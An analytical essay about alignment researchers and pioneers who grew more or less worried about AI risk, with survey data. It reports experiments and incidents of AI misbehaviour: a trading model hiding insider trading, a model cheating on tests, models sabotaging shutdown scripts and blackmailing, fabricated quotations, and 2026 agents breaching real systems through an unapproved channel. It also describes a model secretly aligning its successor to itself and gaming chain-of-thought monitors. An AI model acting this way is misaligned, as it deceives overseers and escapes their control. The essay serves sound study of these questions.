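Turner joined Google DeepMind in November 2023, more than a year after he had become more optimistic, so the change of employer can't explain his reversal. The company does have an obvious interest in safety researchers who think alignment is tractable. He had moved from theory to experiments at the end of 2022, partly because he was tired of arguing with people online.

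## Alignment researchers who became more optimistic about language models

Whereas Alex Turner rejected a theory of how training gives AI systems their goals, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and David Dalrymple became more optimistic mainly because of how language models behaved once built. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports both cases. Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety research organisations Redwood Research and FAR.AI, quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 Dalrymple, who ran a programme on safe AI at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress on alignment.

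Garriga-Alonso argues from experiments that anyone can look up, while Dalrymple relies mostly on his own long conversations with models and on a theory about the nature of morality.

### The case for alignment by default

In November 2025, Garriga-Alonso argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that "the tools we have now will probably suffice". He still thinks alignment will take effort, and he wants companies to keep doing the obvious things and watch for signs of trouble. He was fairly convinced, though not certain, and invited readers to attack the weak points in his argument. They responded at great length, and his replies are often more revealing than the post.

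The post gives no earlier estimate to compare with this one, but Garriga-Alonso evidently once thought the problem very hard. When another researcher wrote in the discussion of having spent a career trying to be the hero who solved an almost impossible problem, Garriga-Alonso replied that he felt exactly the same. He found merely being careful less meaningful than being the "hero that will solve alignment". He also said he had studied the problem for many years.

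Garriga-Alonso argues that language models have contradicted a prediction of the older theory. Developers cannot reward exactly what they want, so they reward something they can measure, such as the number of tests a program passes. The theory predicted that the harder they trained a system on an imperfect measure, the more its goals would diverge from anything people value. Developers have since trained models much harder, and in his view the models have become better at doing what their developers intend. He compares them to "the world's smartest 12-year-old", very nice and somewhat naive.

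Garriga-Alonso then has to explain why models have sometimes behaved badly. In an experiment by Apollo Research, a language model acted as a trader at a struggling firm. One colleague told it that a merger would be announced within hours and warned it about insider trading, while another said that everyone was counting on it. The model bought 2,000 shares and later hid the reason. Garriga-Alonso thinks it had worked out that its managers wanted the trade but preferred not to say so. As evidence, he cites the experiment's finding that clear instructions for or against such behaviour moved its rate to nearly 100% or nearly 0%, respectively.

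This is good evidence that the model had no persistent goal of its own. It is less reassuring for people outside the firm, because an assistant that breaks the law whenever it guesses its boss would want it to is still following its boss's intentions. It also means developers have to think of the right instruction in advance.

Garriga-Alonso's most striking example is a 2025 experiment in which Cundy and Gleave trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a network's internal activity, to recognise when a model was lying. They then trained the model on a reward built from the detector, and lies fell from 25% to 5%. The detector kept working even though they never updated it to guard against the usual worry, that the model would learn to fool it instead of telling the truth. But their setup again gave the model fairly plain hints that it should lie, so the result may not carry over to a model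 with more reason to hide something.

Garriga-Alonso expects jailbreaks to fade as models improve, but his evidence gives this little support. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. FAR.AI found that larger models were not consistently harder to trick unless they had explicit safety training. Larger models did learn more from each example in that training, but attackers still gained more from extra computing power than defenders did. Garriga-Alonso himself called the result "basically a wash".

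He also argues that models cheat on their training tasks much less than he would have expected, and that each release reduces the problem further. A commenter replied by citing Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.5. When researchers gave the model impossible programming tasks, it cheated 35% of the time, even though the prompt asked it to say if a task was unreasonable.

Anthropic found that a model that learns to cheat may start to misbehave in other ways. Telling the model during training that cheating is allowed makes the other misbehaviour rarer. Garriga-Alonso takes this as good news. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said he thinks the technique is a mistake. He suspects that it teaches Claude to treat tests as games where rules don't count, which would explain why Claude played ruthlessly in simulated businesses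 while OpenAI's model played fairly. He admitted that he couldn't prove this, but if he is right, Claude's good behaviour depends on its knowing when a situation is real.

### What good behaviour is evidence of

Several critics denied that the models were behaving well. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document, and it fabricated all of them, then fabricated more when he insisted on real ones. Garriga-Alonso tried the same document. The free version of ChatGPT immediately responded that it could not read the scan, while the paid version gave a short quotation from memory and reported only later that it could not read the file. He attributed this to unreliability, but conceded that such fabrications may be hard to eliminate and that this was "a bit of an update" against his position.

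The critic replied that the inventions were not random, since they were exactly what would have pleased him. Whether or not this counts as lying, the older theory predicted this kind of error in systems that people reward for looking right.

Another critic, who had worked on training models not to scheme, was surprised that anyone had become more hopeful. The training had generalised better than he expected, but not enough, and models were getting better at recognising tests. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during it, so as models improve at this, their good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence of how they will act elsewhere.

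Garriga-Alonso answered that developers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Models write down many kinds of bad intentions there, but he had never seen one plan to take over the world. Models have already read about instrumental convergence, so he asked why they would suddenly begin to act on it. A commenter compared them to a chess program, which does not steer towards good endgames until it is strong enough to recognise one. Garriga-Alonso replied that a chess program that could talk would talk about winning all the time.

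That answer is fair if the model already has such an ambition and merely lacks the skill to pursue it, but less convincing if the ambition would appear only once it was useful. Most people never seriously plan to seize a country, and we can infer little from this about what they would do if they could. As another critic noted, the same reasoning would prove that future AI will never ask for help when it needs it, because present models seldom do.

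When a commenter said that models already evade shutdown, Garriga-Alonso read the research. In the main experiment, a model learned that a machine would shut down when the model asked for its next task, and some models sabotaged the shutdown script. He objected that nothing in the prompt said the model was running on that machine, and that most models allowed the shutdown when the prompt asked them to. He was more convinced by another version, in which xAI's Grok 4 sabotaged the shutdown almost every time and other models did so either never or about 40% of the time. He agreed that "this counts as avoiding shutdown meaningfully". He also accepted that the blackmail experiment Hinton cites showed a mostly aligned model going wrong in a new situation. If developers have to fix every such case separately, he wrote, alignment may be hard after all.

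Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes the middle position that more capable models are better aligned by several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. Suppose the chance of a serious betrayal falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 per task, while the typical task grows from one hour of work to three months, or about 500 hours. If the damage grows in proportion to the work, the expected damage rises 50-fold per task but falls to a tenth per hour of work. The higher stakes then outweigh the improvement only if one large failure is worse than many small ones added together, which is true if nobody can recover from the large one.

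### Using one model to align the next

Garriga-Alonso expects each generation of AI to help align the next, which will be only slightly more capable. He doesn't claim that people can directly supervise something much smarter than they are. Developers already have well-behaved models to start with, and he thinks Claude Opus 3 is a particularly good one. If every model can pass on its values, the process could continue to superintelligence.

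Garriga-Alonso's main evidence that this works is a study in which people answered difficult questions with help from a chatbot. Some questions were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, but the chatbot had the whole text. The people and the chatbot together did better than either alone, which he takes as a sign that weak supervisors can get good work out of a stronger system.

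A commenter who had done follow-up research read some of the conversations and found a less encouraging explanation. In one, the chatbot suggested an answer, and the participant asked for the supporting passage, which supported a different answer. The participant had less information than the chatbot but was the better reader. Supervisors with such an advantage can catch mistakes, but they will have fewer advantages as models improve. Garriga-Alonso replied that an aligned AI would do more of the supervising by then, and admitted that the method could stop working.

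Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who disagreed with Turner about counting arguments, had written an essay on why alignment remains hard and unsolved, and Garriga-Alonso replied to it point by point. Hubinger agrees that current models are quite well aligned, that using one generation to align the next is the main plan, and that this plan has a reasonable chance of working. He worries that the gap between generations is growing because progress in AI is exponential.

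Whether successive models improve by equal or growing steps depends on the unit of measurement. If they can complete tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, each step is twice as large as the last in hours, but all the steps are the same size in doublings. Garriga-Alonso prefers doublings and compares them to loudness, which people hear as rising evenly while sound pressure multiplies. Another commenter supported him by calculating that if the older of two successive models succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, it will complete a two-hour task that splits into two one-hour parts 25% of the time. The newer model succeeds at two-hour tasks 50% of the time, and the comparison is the same at every later doubling.

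Hubinger objected that some tasks don't split like this, and that overseeing a smarter system may be one of them. His argument is the stronger one, because the plan requires the older model to recognise bad work by the newer one, and neither hours nor doublings measure that ability. He added that Anthropic still relied extensively on people to catch alignment problems. Garriga-Alonso called that a fair point and said it should lower confidence in his own view.

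Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for overseeing stronger systems had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would start breaking down once models were far beyond human ability. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, likes that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. But he says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman.

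### Whether people can learn from a serious failure

Garriga-Alonso thinks people can fail at alignment many times and still be all right, learning from each failure as engineers do when a bridge falls. He expects this because he thinks no single model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone. Progress has been smooth, and new models cost enormous amounts of money and improve slowly during training.

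Hubinger accepts that no single model is likely to gain that much power, but he doesn't think it would need to. A misaligned model that works on safety research could quietly align its successor to itself instead of to people, and leave any takeover to a later, more capable system. Garriga-Alonso expects that researchers would see this in the model's chain of thought or internal activity. Hubinger isn't so sure, because a model might ruin an experiment just by flipping a plus to a minus, which doesn't require long reasoning. Even if researchers caught it, they would still have to know how to fix the model. If they trained it until they no longer detected the problem, they might only teach it to avoid detection.

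A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on correcting failures. Suppose 20 generations of AI each align the next one, and each handover has a 5% chance of going wrong. The chance that all 20 go right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If people catch and repair nine out of ten failures before they do lasting harm, the chance of avoiding such harm rises to about 90%. Hubinger's scenario is worrying because people would be unlikely to catch the failure it describes.

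A critic named Simon wrote a long reply to Garriga-Alonso and then debated him in a recorded conversation. Simon thinks that current methods are too weak to scale and that people may have only one chance to get alignment right. The argument for a single chance applies even if AI improves gradually. If AI one day does all the work in the economy, it will at some point have become able to take over, and the safeguards have to work the first time they face a system with that ability. Tests on weaker models can give warning of problems, but they can't fully show whether the safeguards will work on such a system.

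Another participant in the discussion described how alignment could fail without warning. A model might sincerely want to be kind, and its concept of kindness might match ours in every situation anyone has tested but differ in extreme ones. A lie detector would find nothing, because the model would not be lying.

In response to that objection, Garriga-Alonso conceded that people would die if somebody put present models' understanding of values straight into a superintelligence. He doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks models will refine their understanding of morality as they become smarter, though he acknowledged that nobody has completely proven this. His optimism depends on that improvement, but most of his evidence is about how models behave now.

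He now thinks AI systems are less likely to have goals of their own that conflict with their developers' intentions. He remains concerned about bioterrorism and about someone using AI to gain permanent power. He gave a number only for a thought experiment in which a company tries to build an AI that stops all rival projects until 2125, otherwise leaves people alone, and then switches itself off. He thought current methods would have about a 5% chance of failing to align that AI.

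Garriga-Alonso also warned that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it look bigger. Self-interest can't easily explain his own conclusion, because it took away a sense of purpose and led him to leave his job. Leaving shows that he was sincere, but a sincere person can still misjudge how far an encouraging trend will continue.

### David Dalrymple's return to an earlier belief

Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad" online, was optimistic about AI long before he became pessimistic. In 1999, at age eight, he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that extremely intelligent machines would also be extremely wise. Around 2012, he commented on the forum LessWrong that he was "just not worried about AI risk". He recalls this in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a written dialogue with Vals from January 2026.

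In that dialogue he says he changed his mind when AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the podcast he instead credits AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game without human examples and then beat its predecessor. AlphaGo Zero fits his reasoning better, because AlphaGo had studied a huge number of human games, while AlphaGo Zero showed that a machine could become a brilliant strategist without learning anything from people, including their values. If that was possible in Go, it might be possible with more dangerous skills.

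He spent most of the next decade on AI safety. At Oxford he looked for a way to train a machine to be wise and did not find one, so he turned to containment. From 2022 he worked on plans to keep a powerful AI inside a secure system and use only outputs that came with a mathematical proof of safety. By his own account, he assumed in this work that governments would agree to make everyone use such methods. He gave up that assumption after Reuters reported, at the end of 2025, on a Chinese effort to make advanced chips without foreign equipment. He has since left ARIA, where the programme continues.

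Dalrymple had been questioning each new language model since GPT-2 to see whether it was becoming wise. For years he thought they weren't, and he called OpenAI's o3 "a pathological liar". In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 impressed him. In Dalrymple and Alfour's *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), he claims that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading models had "grokked" what it means to be good, meaning that they had grasped a real pattern in the world that humans are also still discovering, instead of just copying human opinions. He compares them to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in the exam.

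He still believes a machine can be strategically brilliant and amoral. But he now thinks the most efficient way to build a capable machine involves teaching it almost every human concept, including moral ones, and that this makes alignment much easier than he had thought.

Dalrymple's explanation starts from the experimental finding that a model trained to write insecure computer code may also begin to praise Hitler. He infers that a model's internal representation has a direction running from evil to good, so that training it in one bad habit moves its whole character towards evil. He thinks training can also move it towards good. In his view, human writing is good on balance, so a model starts out slightly good, and rewarding it for any virtue makes it better in general. He thinks rewarding a model only for passing tests makes it more deceptive, and that this happened to o3. He expects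 companies to avoid this because customers don't want a product that lies to them.

The experiment supports the idea that good traits come together, as do bad ones. It also shows how easily a developer can accidentally worsen a whole group of traits at once. Dalrymple judged Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 to be steps in the wrong direction, before a later model improved. His account of customers applies only to faults they can see.

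Dalrymple's main evidence, his conversations with models, is harder for outsiders to assess. He says standard benchmarks capture wisdom poorly or not at all, but that people who have spent over 1,000 hours with language models can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. According to the podcast's notes, he calls his evidence so empirical "that I can't even transfer the evidence". Gabriel Alfour, his opponent in the dialogue, said that models regularly tried to deceive him, and argued that they give different people contradictory answers and tend to amplify whatever a person brings to them. People who spend long enough with anything also pick up its associations and tastes, whatever they think they believe. If so, long experience with models would make Dalrymple more confident but not more accurate.

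Dalrymple once took this danger seriously. In late 2024 he publicly discouraged people from having such conversations at all, and he acknowledges that he would then have been very suspicious of someone who regained confidence by talking to AI systems. He may still be right about the models, but outsiders can't give his impressions much weight until someone finds a way to test them.

The 5–8% figure also excludes outcomes that many other people would consider disasters. Dalrymple thinks it would be a mistake for recognisably human systems to keep control of the long-run future. According to the podcast's notes, he considers the gradual disempowerment of biological humans "one hundred percent inevitable" and not necessarily bad. He would therefore not count a world in which benevolent machines permanently overruled people as a catastrophe. If he once did, part of the fall from 40–50% reflects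 a change in his values rather than his predictions. Transformer describes both figures as estimates of extinction, which such a change would affect less, but his remarks cover a wider set of outcomes. The podcast's introduction, which an AI model wrote, puts his 2022 figure in the seventies, so his estimate may have fallen in stages.

Dalrymple calls the risk unacceptable even at 5–8%, and by mid-2026 he put it at less than 5%. He still expects rogue AI, but his estimate is low because he thinks a large coalition of good AI systems will contain it. He argues that if 20 systems work together and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning on people on a given day, a majority will never do so at once. This is right if the systems fail independently. If all 20 share a flaw that makes them fail together, the chance is still 1 in 1,000 each day, or about 31% over a year. Dalrymple thinks giving each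 system different instructions would probably make them different enough, and that using different underlying models would be safer still.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the computers of real organisations during tests that should have been sealed off. The largest case involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which exchanged messages through an unapproved channel.

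Garriga-Alonso had argued that more training makes models better at following their developers' intentions, but no developer intended these incidents. In September 2026 a reader commented on his post that it had "not aged well". Garriga-Alonso could reply that the agents had been told to practise hacking, so they took a task too far rather than revealing a hidden wish for power. He could also say that the companies found the failures and the world recovered, which fits his comparison to bridges. Both replies are somewhat persuasive. But the incidents were much more serious than a chatbot inventing quotations, and they happened at companies that were trying hard to prevent them.

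The case with hundreds of agents poses a bigger problem for Dalrymple's coalition, because it suggests that copies of a model can go wrong together. He did warn that an AI should treat a simulation as real because it can't be sure it is in one, and agents that reach real systems from inside a test show why that matters. However, his explanation of Claude's ruthlessness doesn't apply to OpenAI's agents, because he said that only Anthropic trained its models in the way he blamed.

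It is unclear whether either man has changed his estimate since. Dalrymple gave his figure of less than 5% before the incidents became public. In the same interview he said a big warning shot, "something genuinely different from misuse", could persuade people that they had been wrong to grow more optimistic, though he thought it unlikely. The incidents were different from misuse because nobody ordered the agents to attack those organisations, but they were far smaller than the catastrophe whose likelihood he was estimating.

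## Who did not change, and how common reversals are

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has watched the same language models improve, but he isn't alarmed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 0%, compared with about 50% for Hinton and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. These figures are rough because they come from the website of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Hinton now usually says 10 to 20%, and Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put his estimate below 1%.

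To find out how common reversals are, we have to count researchers who did not change their minds, like LeCun, as well as those who did, like Hinton, and also the thousands whom no reporter has interviewed.

### Why LeCun is not worried

In October 2024 LeCun wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and that this was consistent with a forecast by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Bengio's range is 5 to 20 years. Their timelines are therefore similar, and they disagree mainly about how dangerous human-level AI would be once it arrived.

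LeCun expects human-level AI to come from a design other than language models, because he thinks they lack an understanding of the physical world and cannot plan. In 2025 talks, he compared their training data with a child's. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes of visual data. A large language model trains on about the same amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read, yet it can't clear a table as the child can. LeCun infers from such failures that text is the wrong training material, whereas Hinton infers from how much chatbots know that their way of learning may be better than ours.

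He has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one word at a time. If each word has a 0.1% chance of sending the answer wrong, a 1,000-word answer has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of staying right. The calculation assumes that the model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models such as o1 often backtrack after a wrong step, so the argument is weaker than it was when he first made it.

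LeCun responds to fears of losing control of AI by proposing to build obedience into its design. When Hinton suggested in August 2025 that AI should have something like a maternal instinct, LeCun replied on LinkedIn that he had been proposing a version of this for years. In his design, a system predicts the result of each possible action, assigns it a penalty, and chooses the action with the lowest penalty. Some of the penalties are permanent guardrails, which might include submission to humans and empathy. Suppose a delivery robot can save ten seconds by driving through a crowd. If the guardrail adds a penalty equal to a million seconds of delay whenever the robot predicts an injury, the robot will go round the crowd, whatever its customer tells it.

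This would be better than relying on training alone, but somebody still has to write the guardrails. Software can estimate the chance of a collision, but nobody knows how to write a formula for submission to humans that a very capable system couldn't satisfy in some unintended way. Bengio raised the same difficulty about safety rules in ordinary language. LeCun thinks engineers will solve such problems as they arise, much as they made jet engines reliable by building and improving them. He also thinks the wish to dominate evolved in social animals and that a machine would have no reason to share it, though the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on machines having that wish.

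His two main reassurances also depend on each other. He thinks language models are safe because they are limited, and that guardrails will make their successors safe. If language models turn out to be less limited than he expects, the second reassurance won't apply to them, because they don't have the design he recommends.

LeCun has a stake in these opinions. He worked for Meta for more than a decade and left at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds the kind of system he favours. But the new company can't be the source of his opinion that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, because he was already saying so in his 2019 debate with Bengio and Stuart Russell.

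### Sutton and Yudkowsky

Richard Sutton, who has worked on reinforcement learning since the late 1970s and won a Turing Award for it, is also unworried, but he disagrees with LeCun about what will happen. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. He reasoned that humanity has no single government that could prevent it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. Hinton could accept nearly all of that, but Sutton thinks we should regard these successors somewhat like our children, try to give them good values, and be proud of them.

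Sutton and Dalrymple both expect people to lose their leading position, and both think that could be a good outcome. Asking Sutton for his probability of catastrophe would therefore reveal little about his forecast. If either man came to value human control more, he would sound newly alarmed even though his predictions had not changed.

Yudkowsky has held the opposite view just as consistently, but only since his early twenties. As a teenager in 1996, he wrote that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded an institute to hasten it. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and then do it, which is close to what Dalrymple believed at eight. Within a few years, as he recalled in essays from 2008, he realised that a mind can be extremely intelligent and still have goals that would be terrible for us. The institute,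 now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began working to prevent the kind of disaster that his original plan might have helped to cause.

He has since become more pessimistic. In 2022 he wrote that humanity's chances were so poor that it should at least aim to fail with dignity, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that training gives a system drives that match its developers' wishes only in the conditions of training. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it came with calories, but people later invented calorie-free sweeteners. Language models' good grasp of human values hasn't reassured him, because he always expected a clever machine to understand what people want but doubts that it would care. Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple disagree, and think the models' good behaviour is evidence that they do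 care, at least somewhat.

Yudkowsky has been worried about AI risk since the early 2000s, but he has become much more pessimistic since then. Checking only whether he was worried would miss that change.

### Good, Weizenbaum and Hofstadter

Other researchers changed their minds long before ChatGPT. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, began a 1965 paper: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

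James Barrat reports in his 2013 book *Our Final Invention* that Good dropped this hope. In unpublished autobiographical notes from 1998, when he was 81, Good wrote of himself in the third person that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over. Good had once thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century, and by 1998 he could see that it was late. He therefore became more afraid while AI was arriving more slowly than he had forecast, whereas Hinton and Bengio became afraid when it arrived faster. The evidence is only a few sentences, and Good doesn't say in them when he changed his mind.

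Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, in 1966. One version imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning a user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him write it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists thought programs like it could treat patients. This disturbed him, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should never give computers certain jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if computers could do them.

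Weizenbaum's change doesn't fit the definition of a reversal very well, although he is often described as the first builder to turn against AI. He was shocked by how readily people trusted a program he knew to be simple, rather than afraid that machines would surpass people. He would have had the same objection if AI had never improved.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), is a much closer match to Hinton. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3 was clueless about how clueless it was, and gave examples of its nonsensical answers to nonsensical questions. About a year later he said in a podcast interview that some of his deepest beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon be as far beyond us as we are beyond cockroaches. He said he had always thought machines could rival people in principle, but had expected this to take so long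 that he didn't worry. His case is one of the better documented because he published his earlier opinion of the models at the time.

Even so, the change was less sudden than those two dates suggest. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, describes a 2014 meeting at Google where he told the engineers he was terrified. He feared then that some shallow trick might reproduce the creativity he most admired in people, such as Chopin's. By 2023 he thought this was close to happening.

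### Surveys of a changing crowd

Surveys can show whether ordinary researchers moved in the same direction. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covers 2,778 researchers and reuses nearly all the questions from the 2016 and 2022 rounds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019. Respondents to all four were asked to assume that high-level or human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Their answers are therefore close to a risk estimate conditional on such intelligence existing.

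| Year of survey | Respondents | Year by which such machines have a 50% chance of existing | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2058 | 5% |
| 2019 | 289 (date), 373 (outcome) | 2060 | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

The 2016 date comes from a reanalysis by Zhang and colleagues. The four rounds aren't perfectly comparable. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the definition required machines to beat people at every task. In 2019, most respondents saw an easier definition, which required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that the 2019 survey changed many questions.

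Between the last two rounds, held before and after ChatGPT's release, the forecast date moved 13 years closer while the median conditional risk didn't change. Researchers seem to have responded to the new language models by moving their dates closer, as Hinton did, but without becoming much more afraid of what would follow. Many weren't complacent to begin with. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. An optimist with that view could sign a public warning about extinction without having changed their mind.

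These surveys can't show how many individual researchers reversed, because each survey drew a new sample. If five researchers put the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, and the first and last then swapped estimates, two of the five would have reversed but the median would still be 5%. The median can also change without anyone changing their mind, if different people reply, which may be why it dipped to 2% in 2019.

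Comparing professions in a single survey doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. In Field's survey, respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.6 on the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than oneself), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents appear to fall into two camps with settled opinions, and Field describes two distinct worldviews.

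But people can move between camps. A builder who becomes afraid may take a job in safety and learn its vocabulary, and a survey would then count him as a worried safety researcher. Bengio would probably now fall into that group. Each profession could therefore look unanimous even if many people had switched. Field's sample also provides little evidence about veterans, since the academics in it had a median of only about five years' experience in machine learning.

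### Asking the same people twice

To measure individual change, researchers have to survey the same people again. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the earlier answers. The group's date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, shortly before language models began to improve dramatically.

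The shift was not statistically significant, and it depended on how the question was asked. Some participants gave the probability that such machines would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years, while others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In one test, the change was significant for the first group (p = 0.03) but not for the second (p = 0.86). A real change of mind should have appeared in both groups.

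The panel also answered the question about extremely bad outcomes, but Zhang and colleagues combined its answers with those of the new sample, so the paper gives no figure for how individuals' opinions of the risk changed. The matched group includes only 14% of the original respondents, so it could easily miss those whose views or careers had changed the most.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller but more intensive study from April and May 2023. The organisers chose 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

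The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so severe that, for example, the population stayed below a million for a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so they hadn't simply misunderstood each other.

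Some of the small movement had causes outside the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had come out weeks before the project started, and Hinton left Google while it was under way. One sceptic raised an estimate partly because of how much risk Hinton and other developers saw.

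The two sides were closer on some other questions. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. When the organisers extended the period to a thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a large fall in population or wellbeing, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. But the sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the concerned group expected this in 2045. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

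Participants also forecast whether other people would change their minds by 2030. The concerned group gave a median probability of 20% that at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their estimate of the risk had halved, while the sceptics gave 3%. If that happened, the concerned participants would lower their own median estimate of the risk to 6%. The concerned group gave a 30% chance that the typical superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more, and the sceptics gave 5%. Each group thought a large shift among its own experts was unlikely but possible.

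How many of the 22 changed their minds depends on what counts as a change:

- Nobody changed sides. At the end, the least worried member of the concerned group was at 2.4% and the most worried sceptic at 2%.
- Two people moved by at least ten percentage points, both in the concerned group. One went from 65% to 55% and the other from 60% to 30%.
- Six people at least doubled or halved their estimate, leaving out one who was correcting a typing mistake. Five of these were sceptics.

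One of the five raised an estimate a hundredfold, from one in a hundred million to one in a million, but that is still too low to call the participant a convert. The person who went from 60% to 30% had become much more hopeful but was still very worried.

The study may make people look more stubborn than they are, because the organisers recruited participants who disagreed strongly, and eight weeks is less time than Bengio needed. But experts in other fields seem fairly similar. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which asked scholars about joint projects with their intellectual opponents, found that about 34% reported some change in belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory.

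### Which changes become news

None of the 22 would have made the news, not even the one who cut an estimate from 60% to 30%. Newspapers report a change of mind when the person is famous, the change is large and the story is easy to tell. Hinton's met all three conditions, and he also resigned. Reporters have little reason to write about a professor who put the risk at 5% in 2015 and still does.

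Newspaper profiles of researchers who changed their minds don't show how common reversals are. Suppose there are 1,000 veteran AI researchers and newspapers have room to profile three who reversed. Readers would see the same three profiles whether 10 or 100 of the 1,000 had reversed.

Publicity also affects which kind of reversal people hear about. The general public is more interested in a builder who comes to fear his own invention than in an alignment researcher who has become less worried. On the forums where alignment researchers write, an essay that rejects a well-known argument for catastrophe often attracts more readers than one that repeats it. Comparing famous builders who became alarmed with famous alignment researchers who became reassured therefore can't show which change is more common. LeCun does get attention for not changing his mind, but largely because he contradicts two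 equally famous colleagues.

A similar selection bias affects older cases. Good's remark about extinction was in unpublished notes, and we know about it because Barrat was writing a book on the dangers of AI. If some other pioneer privately became less worried in old age, probably nobody has looked for the evidence.

### What rate the evidence supports

One way to avoid this selection is to start from a list made for another purpose. The Turing Award committee chose Hinton, Bengio and LeCun in 2019, before any of them was known for changing his mind about AI risk. Two of the three later reversed. But even if they were a random sample of leading builders, two out of three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99% (95% confidence interval). They also knew each other well and reacted to the same events, so they provide less evidence than three independent cases would.

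The adversarial collaboration puts a rough upper limit on how often people change sides. If none of 22 people does so in two months, the true rate for people like them could be as high as about 13% over that period. At a rate of 1% every two months, a study of this size would probably record no changes, but 26% of people would change sides within five years. The result therefore rules out frequent conversions during two months of discussion, but not a substantial number over a career.

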